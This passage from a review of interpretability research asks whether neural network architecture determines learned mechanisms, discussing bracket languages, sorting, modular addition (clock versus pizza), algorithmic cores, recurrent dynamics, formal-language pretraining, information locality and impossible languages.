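where the numbers $E_{abc}$ are random but fixed for each grammar. When $\beta$ is small, the grammar is dense, with many likely pairs for each symbol. Above $\beta = 2$ it is sparse, and each symbol has only a handful of likely pairs however large the vocabulary $V$ is.

The network had to predict the fourth symbol from the first three. The third symbol is the most direct clue because it shares the fourth's parent, while the first two are related to the fourth only through the root. With a dense grammar ($\beta = 1.2$), the transformer first learned to use the third symbol, after a number of steps proportional to $V$. After a long plateau, it began to benefit from the first two, at a number of steps proportional to $V^3$. With a sparse grammar ($\beta = 6$), it learned to use all three at once, in about $\sqrt{V}$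 steps. These results are averages over eight grammars and sets of starting weights, and the fitted exponents were 1.00, 3.04 and 0.44.

Learning in stages, which Parley also observed, is therefore not something transformers always do. But Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained only transformers, so a recurrent network might have different exponents or might follow the same schedule. The exponents also depend on the optimiser. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the exponents 1 and 1/2 for a table of adjustable scores that predicts one symbol from the previous one, trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent would give 2 and 1.

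The grammar may affect how much depth a transformer needs. In preliminary tests, one attention layer seemed to be enough for very sparse grammars, but closer to $\beta = 2$ the network needed a second layer to make the best possible predictions. So limited depth may explain why a transformer fails on one grammar, yet make no difference on another grammar with the same tree.

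## Whether one architecture yields one mechanism

Initial weights, objectives and data all affect what a network learns, so architecture can be only part of the explanation. If it is a large part, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task from different random seeds, should be alike inside. Whether they are depends on what we compare:

| Level | Two networks agree if |
|---|---|
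| Weights | they have the same weights, perhaps after reordering their units |
| Representations | a simple map, usually linear, turns one network's activations into the other's |
| Algorithm | they go through the same intermediate steps |
| Input–output behaviour | they give the same answers |

Raw weights almost never agree between networks, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the computation. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent orderings. The networks being compared usually agree in behaviour, because experimenters pick ones that solve the task. That leaves the two levels between weights and behaviour to compare.

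*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) adds that components can also be alike in their position in the network, when they form during training, and their links to other components. Across four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine seeds each, attention heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network were less consistent. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

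### Attention maps on nested brackets

After "([()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the last bracket still open. A transformer could predict the "]" by attending to the "[", much as a stack machine reads the top of its stack. Researchers had seen such attention patterns in trained networks, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that many other patterns work just as well.

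Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer adds up one vector for each bracket so far, and layer normalisation rescales the sum to a fixed length. Suppose a matched pair such as contributes $s$ to the sum and the rest of the string contributes $v$. Inserting $\beta$ extra pairs gives

$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\| v + \beta s \|}$$

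If $s$ is not zero, this vector approaches $s / \|s\|$ as $\beta$ grows, and the information in $v$ about which bracket is still open disappears. A network that is correct at every length must therefore have $s = 0$, so that the two brackets of a matched pair cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and show that it is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are suitably independent and the last feed-forward network is large enough.

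The condition restricts attention very little. For each matched pair, the ratio of the attention on the opening bracket to the attention on the closing bracket must be the same whichever closing bracket the network has just read. Even uniform attention satisfies this. Let $r_d$ stand for an open round bracket at depth $d$ and $q_d$ for an open square one, and let each closing bracket contribute the negative of its partner's vector. Leaving out the start marker, "([()" then gives

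$$r_1 + q_2 + r_3 - r_3 = r_1 + q_2$$

The feed-forward network can use this sum to identify the deepest open bracket as square. The network therefore handles nesting correctly, even though its attention map is flat and doesn't show the nesting. Transformers that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way were more than 99 per cent accurate.

A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues start with a large random transformer, four times as deep as the networks they want to imitate, and set some of its weights to zero. For any matrix they choose, they can with high probability obtain two networks that share that matrix exactly but compute different functions. This works because many of the layers only pass their input on, and these layers can be at any depth. The proof shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training produces them.

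Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting up to depth four. All were at least 97 per cent accurate at predicting closing brackets. They then compared the attention maps that networks trained from 40 random seeds produced on one string. The summed squared difference between maps averaged about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for maps generated at random. When they fixed the first layer so that it gave only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Restricting the architecture thus made the networks much more alike, as the architectural account would predict.

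The comparison with random maps exaggerates the disagreement, because random maps spread their attention over many positions. Two maps that each put all their attention on a single position, but not the same one, would differ by 2 in every row. The networks also hadn't fully learned the language, since their accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Networks that violated the balance condition more were less accurate, and an extra training objective that encouraged balance improved accuracy. Some of the variety in attention may therefore come from networks making different errors on long strings.

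These results concern attention maps and individual matrices, so they are evidence against inferring a mechanism from a single component. They don't show that the networks use different algorithms. The theorem shows that matched brackets cancel in all fully correct networks of this kind, but finding this shared property requires looking at attention and value vectors together.

### Two ways to sort

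The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues learned different algorithms, since some need their second attention layer and others work perfectly without it. All had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order, so the initial weights must account for the difference. With both layers initialised at a scale of 0.01, 26 per cent of 100 networks learned the two-stage solution, the one that works on longer lists. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100 per cent, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

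Architecture still affected how many attention layers a network was likely to use. In one set of experiments, every network with vectors of length 32 used both layers, while none with vectors of length 80 did. The range of numbers also mattered, as almost all networks used one layer when the numbers went up to 64 and most used two when they went up to 512. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that networks learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity.

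In the two-stage solution, the first layer seems to narrow the second layer's search for the next number. When the experimenters forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current one and the chosen one. At typical gaps between neighbouring numbers, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the first. On lists eight times as long as those used in training, the first layer of a two-stage network attended noticeably to 3.1 numbers on average, compared with 8.7 for the first layer of a one-stage network.

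In most of the two-stage networks, the first layer could handle consecutive numbers on its own, but in a minority it could not. On a related task, making change with the largest coin first, networks varied more continuously in how much they relied on the second layer, so the clean split in sorting may be unusual.

Strictly speaking, the two kinds of sorting network don't compute the same function, because one-stage networks fail on consecutive numbers even at the training length. The two permutation algorithms that transformers learn also give different results on longer sequences. In both cases, the mechanisms agree on inputs that were common in training and differ on others, so which one a network learns has practical consequences.

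### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition seemed to be a case where architecture determines which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some of the networks arranged the numbers around a circle, placing each number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The paper describes two ways to add numbers on such a circle.

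The "clock" algorithm adds the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, and doubling this angle also gives 30°. Averaging requires no multiplication, and a feed-forward network can approximate the doubling with absolute values.

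The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined was 32.8 per cent accurate with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

The algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

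$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Only the pizza score depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. In a network with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A second test measured whether the output responds in the same way to small changes in either number's vector, as the pizza algorithm implies. The similarity between the responses was 0.99 with uniform attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the share of ordinary attention, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

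Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They examined the inputs to the feed-forward units just after attention, grouping units that respond to the same frequency. To a good approximation, each unit receives

$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

If $\varphi = \psi$ in every unit, the activations for all pairs $(a, b)$ lie on a flat disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the activations form a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) in four dimensions. Neither case gives the circle that the clock algorithm would produce at this stage.

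Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong's group and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance in each. They then trained hundreds of new networks and compared where their units responded most strongly. Networks with uniform attention and networks with ordinary attention were 0.034 apart on a measure of distance between distributions. Networks without attention that received the two number vectors side by side were 0.17 to 0.20 away from both, and formed a torus. Because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc, the researchers treat all these networks as variants of one solution.

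*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description of the solution that clock and pizza networks share. In both, a unit with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds to numbers about four away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group of units therefore narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced values, and several groups together single out one. The paper compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors.

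The new evidence makes a pure clock algorithm unlikely in these networks, but ordinary attention still makes a difference. The two kinds of network responded quite differently to small changes, with a distance of 0.78 on the same type of measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some units in networks with ordinary attention receive an extra term that depends directly on $a+b$, which attention can supply by multiplying. The two groups of networks also had different learning rates and weight penalties, so attention may not be the only cause of this difference.

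The dispute is partly about the level at which to compare networks. Zhong and colleagues inferred the algorithms from output scores and gradients, while the reply relies mainly on the shape of the representations. A torus and its flattened projection count as the same only if we ignore the information that flattening removes, such as which of the two numbers came first. Many networks also fall outside the original comparison. Only 34 per cent of Zhong's one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular number vectors. The rest had learned other arrangements, which the paper left for future work.

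### Algorithmic cores

The broadest claim of agreement comes from Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a network's activations that is enough for a task and that the network cannot do the task without. The procedure for finding one has four steps:

1. Record the activations on many inputs in a matrix $H$, and measure how the outputs respond to small changes in those activations, which gives a second matrix $J$.
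2. Decompose the product $HJ^\top$ to find directions along which the activations vary and which also affect the output. Keep the few strongest.
3. Delete everything outside the core and check that the network still works. Then delete only the core and check that performance falls to about chance.
4. Examine the core's coordinates $z$, or fit a matrix $A$ such that $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$. Its eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can be compared across networks.

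Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on a chain of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a core of three dimensions out of 64, and the cores were at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another. But after the best linear matching, the cores' coordinates had an average correlation of about 0.99, and the eigenvalues of $A$ closely matched those of the chain.

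Much of this agreement follows from the task. If a core records only the current symbol, it contains four points. A linear map with a shift can turn any four points in three-dimensional space into any other four, as long as neither set lies in a plane. A matrix fitted to predict the core's next state will then have the chain's eigenvalues, whatever code the network uses for the symbols. The result shows that the networks represent the same information, as they do with belief states, but little about how they compute their predictions.

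The same is true to some extent of modular addition. Repeatedly adding 1 modulo 53 returns to the starting number after 53 steps, so any matrix that performs this addition exactly must consist of rotations by multiples of 1/53 of a turn. Schiffman found such rotations in all three networks trained on the task. But the task does not determine which rotations a network uses or how many, and these differed between runs.

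The cores also kept changing after the networks had learned the task, even though the architecture and the answers stayed the same. While large weights were still penalised, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the networks came to use nearly all 26 possible rotations. Schiffman's explanation is that spreading a computation over many small weights can give a lower sum of squares than concentrating it in a few large ones. When the penalty was switched off after the networks had learned to generalise, the cores stayed compact.

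The evidence from pretrained language models is harder to attribute to the form of the task. In six models from four families, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. This suggests that the models represent the same variable, but it doesn't show that they work out the number of the subject in the same way.

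Schiffman came closer to comparing algorithms by using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the models should predict "Mary". One core was at the repeated name and another at the last word. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first core to the second in one model, then translated it into another model's coordinates. The translated map predicted on average 60 per cent of the change that swapping the first core caused in the second. A map fitted in the same model predicted 77 per cent. The models therefore seem to share at least part of a computational step, though such a map is little evidence of what happens in the layers between the two cores.

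### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Researchers can compare recurrent networks by how their hidden states move instead of where they lie. A fixed point is a hidden state that stays the same as long as the input does. For example, a network that computes parity could hold its answer through a long run of zeros by staying at one of two fixed points.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks with different architectures and activation functions on three tasks. The geometry of their hidden states varied considerably with both, but the topology of their fixed points (how these points connect) varied much less. Near the fixed points, the hidden states also moved in similar ways, for example in slightly unstable oscillations. Small differences, such as in the frequency of these oscillations, clustered by architecture.

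So the networks differed in their representations, but their dynamics, which are closer to an algorithm, were largely the same. The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, but the paper reports that the vast majority had the same number on each task, so this limit probably did not hide much variation. The parity networks of He and colleagues differed in how many units carried the answer, but this does not show whether they went through different sequences of states.

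*Automata in Space* (Llarena, 2024) uses Marr's levels of analysis to compare recurrent and feed-forward networks on parity and two simpler languages. The recurrent networks switched between regions of their hidden space that correspond to the automaton's states. The feed-forward networks, among which the paper includes transformers, counted symbols and then converted the counts into an answer. We would expect this difference if recurrence favours a flipping bit and attention favours a counter. But Llarena built some of the parity networks by hand, including transformers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about which mechanisms training tends to produce.

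Llarena also shows that if we break a feed-forward network's count into single additions, each addition corresponds to a move in the same automaton. The counter and the flipping bit use the same algorithm at this level of description, but different algorithms at a more detailed level, because only the counter keeps the total.

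## Whether the findings carry over to natural language

Formal languages have few symbols, their rules have no exceptions, and the experimenter decides how often each string occurs. Natural text is nothing like this. Large language models also train on so much text that the data might settle what the architecture settles in a small experiment. We can see why by treating training, very roughly, as Bayesian updating between two functions $f$ and $g$:

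$$\log \frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} + \sum_{x \in D} \log \frac{p_f(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the bias, which does not depend on the size of the dataset $D$. The sum compares how well the two functions predict the data. If one predicts better on average, the sum keeps growing and eventually outweighs the bias. But if both make the same predictions throughout the data, the sum stays at zero, and the bias still determines how the model treats unfamiliar input.

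*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* cites earlier findings that architecture can matter less as models grow, but adds that models may need to be so large because their inductive biases are unsuitable. Today's leading language models have very similar architectures. Small variations among them make little difference, but this is weak evidence about larger changes, such as replacing attention with recurrence.

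### Training on formal languages before text

If formal languages had nothing in common with natural ones, practice on them should not help a network learn text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens of a formal language, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. They compared four formal languages, each with 500 tokens:

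| Language | Rule |
|---|---|
| NEST | correctly nested brackets of 250 types |
| CROSS | every bracket closes eventually, but pairs may cross |
| REP | ten random tokens, then the same ten again |
| RAND | random tokens |

CROSS helped most with all three natural languages, followed by NEST, REP and RAND. The distances between opening and closing brackets had the same distribution in CROSS and NEST, so distance can't explain the difference. Mixing just 1 per cent CROSS into NEST gave clearly better results than NEST alone. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky conclude that a bias towards crossing links is more useful for learning language than a bias towards recursion.

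In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation that also involves the architecture. They suggest that a formal language helps if it has hierarchical structure and a C-RASP program, which would make it easy for transformers to learn at every length. Crossing brackets have such a program because they need only one counter for each type, but nested brackets of several types have no such program.

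Hu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer first on one of four formal languages, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Starting with crossing brackets gave the lowest loss on text, followed by nested brackets, each with 64 bracket types. Both helped more than starting with additional web text. Copying a string did not reduce the loss, and random strings increased it. Too much training on a formal language was harmful, and the best amount for crossing brackets was the smallest tested, 500 steps.

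A warm-up on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reduced the total number of tokens a billion-parameter model needed to reach the same loss by 33 per cent, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion. Strings that matched only the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples helped less than the bracket language itself, so these local statistics don't fully explain the benefit.

The results only partly support the proposed explanation. Brackets of one type are hierarchical and have a C-RASP program, yet they helped less than nested brackets of 64 types, which have no such program. The larger vocabulary may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues tested only transformers. If the ranking depends on what transformers learn easily, it should differ for recurrent networks.

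To test whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for crossing brackets. After training the model on text, they kept these heads and replaced each of the other heads' output with its average. The model predicted text better with these heads than with a random half or the other half, though not as well as with all of them. The heads were therefore still important, but their function may have changed. Training on brackets could have given them useful starting weights that training on text then adapted for something else.

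### A preference for local information

In natural language, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, a property called information locality. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measure it by how uncertain the next symbol $y$ is when a reader sees only the previous $m-1$ symbols $c$:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c,\,y} P(c, y) \log P(y \mid c)$$

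They altered about 200,000 English sentences in reversible ways that preserve length. Reversing every sentence raised $H_4$ only from 2.92 to 2.98. Shuffling words within windows of three raised it to 3.68, and shuffling all the words in each sentence, with one fixed order for each sentence length, raised it to 4.60. None of these changes alters the uncertainty of the text for a reader who can use the whole context. Yet across 124 versions of the text, $H_4$ accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in test loss for both LSTMs and transformers.

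Someya and colleagues found the same tendency in languages from random finite automata, so a result from formal languages agrees with one from English. Their finding also suggests that the preference is not specific to attention. They caution that the evidence is correlational. The shuffles that damage local information most also follow more complicated rules, which could itself make them harder to learn.

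McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested locality more directly by comparing independent sequences that were interleaved with the same sequences placed one after another. When two sequences are interleaved, the previous symbol comes from the other sequence and gives no information about the next. With nine, the previous eight symbols give no information. GPT-2 Small learned every language to within 1 per cent of the best possible loss, but took longer as the gap between symbols from the same sequence grew.

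A model trained to fill in hidden symbols, using context on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the others. The preference may therefore come partly from the training objective of predicting text in order. But the two models also encode position differently, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these two differences.

The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that language models have two biases that match natural language, one towards information locality and one towards low sensitivity (outputs that depend little on single symbols). The evidence for locality is more direct, because shuffling text changes how far apart related words are but doesn't isolate sensitivity. The main results on sensitivity come from small networks trained on binary strings.

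### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission* by training GPT-2 Small on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others moved a verb's number marking four words or tokens to the right, because linguists generally hold that no human grammar counts words.

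GPT-2 learned English most efficiently. It had the most difficulty with random shuffles, followed by shuffles with a fixed order for each sentence length. Models without positional encodings gave similar results. Kallini and colleagues also examined how the models handled the counting rules and found modular mechanisms much like those one would expect for natural grammar, even though these rules are unnatural.

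Later experiments with more languages gave less consistent results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages and altered versions of each. It usually learned both versions about equally well, and sometimes learned the altered one more easily. Ease of learning varied much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions.

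Information locality may partly explain this. One of Ziv and colleagues' changes swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence, which leaves most of the local context intact, so a model with a bias toward locality should have little difficulty learning the result. That bias doesn't explain why GPT-2 sometimes did better on the altered language.

Researchers debated these experiments in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which in 2026 published Futrell and Mahowald's article on language models with commentaries and a reply. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that any learner would struggle with the hardest languages in Kallini and colleagues' experiment, because these were either random or required learning a separate word order for every sentence length. They consider it more important that models learned several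 other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which suggests that the models lack the human bias. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) similarly concludes that the models cannot inform theories of how children learn.

In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald point out that every impossible version of English Kallini and colleagues tested was harder to learn than English itself. They also argue that a model can share some human biases but not all. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, so requiring learners to fail on impossible languages may be too strict a test even for humans.

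The two sides agree on much of the data but disagree about how large a difference should count. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues' ordering of impossible languages is arbitrary, because no accepted theory ranks them by degree. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes redesigning models to better separate possible from impossible languages, for example by limiting the models' memory to strengthen their preference for locality.

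That proposal would provide better evidence about architecture than most existing experiments, which compare languages within a single architecture. Comparisons between architectures have given mixed results. LSTMs and transformers both did better with local information but responded differently to word order in White and Cotterell's artificial grammars.

### Transformers tuned to particular data

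If enough data made architecture irrelevant, changing the architecture should not improve results on ordinary text. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* tests this by extending Teney and colleagues' learned activation functions to the feed-forward and attention layers of transformers. The researchers fit these functions to a dataset while training several networks that share them, then freeze the functions and train new networks with them from scratch.

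The tuned transformers often learned algorithmic tasks much faster, about two to three times as fast on four-digit addition and nested arithmetic. They also varied less between random seeds. For copying, the experimenters trained the weights on strings of up to 10 symbols and tuned the curves on strings of up to 15. The resulting networks did better on strings of 16 to 20 symbols, though still not perfectly. Part of this improvement came from the longer strings used to tune the curves.

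Curves that helped one algorithmic task often hurt another, and many did worse than a standard transformer. When benefits did transfer, it was mostly between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal order and addition with them in reverse.

The gains on text were smaller. On a collection of children's stories, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, depending on network size. The advantage shrank as training went on, as one would expect if data gradually outweighed the bias. Curves tuned on one text or code dataset usually worked about as well on another.

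*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* improves the method and applies it to more than 6,000 models of 40 to 120 million parameters. Tuning improved results on all seven datasets, which covered natural language, code and school mathematics. Only 128 numbers carried over to the new networks. Curves tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful curves reflected more than word frequencies.

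Here too, a change that helped one domain could hurt another. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than standard functions when applied to text and code, while curves tuned on natural language did about as well as standard functions when applied to mathematics. Tuning raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for a model trained on all types of mathematics question, but by 3.5 to 7.5 points for models trained on a single type. A general-purpose architecture therefore seems to be a compromise between tasks, at least for models of this size.

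The earlier paper reports that improvements can transfer between text split into single characters and text split into larger pieces, but in the later paper, architectures tuned for single characters did not transfer at all to other language datasets. The later paper also uses a different method, placing the attention curves elsewhere, so it is unclear which result is more general.

### Evidence from larger models

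The experiments that vary architecture most widely use the smallest models. Research on larger models usually examines finished networks or changes something other than the architecture:

| Finding | Largest models tested | What the experimenters varied |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks generalise better when tracking states | about 5 million parameters in Ebrahimi and colleagues' main comparison | recurrence or attention |
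| Tuned nonlinear functions improve learning of text | 120 million parameters | nonlinear functions |
| Interleaved sequences slow learning | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | distance between related symbols |
| Practice on brackets saves text | 1 billion parameters | earlier training |
| Class words align with descriptions of their class | LLaMA3-8B, about 8 billion parameters | nothing, because the model was already trained |

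Li and colleagues' results on permutations fall between these groups. They show that a transformer pretrained on text can still learn a scan. But the models learned it from artificial sequences, so the results are not evidence that they use a scan to follow the events in a story.

Comparing pretrained models from different developers doesn't solve this problem, because their training data usually differ along with their architectures. For example, the similar representations of singular and plural that Schiffman found could come from the structure of English. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train recurrent networks and transformers on the same text, at a scale where both learn the grammar well, and then compare how they compute it.
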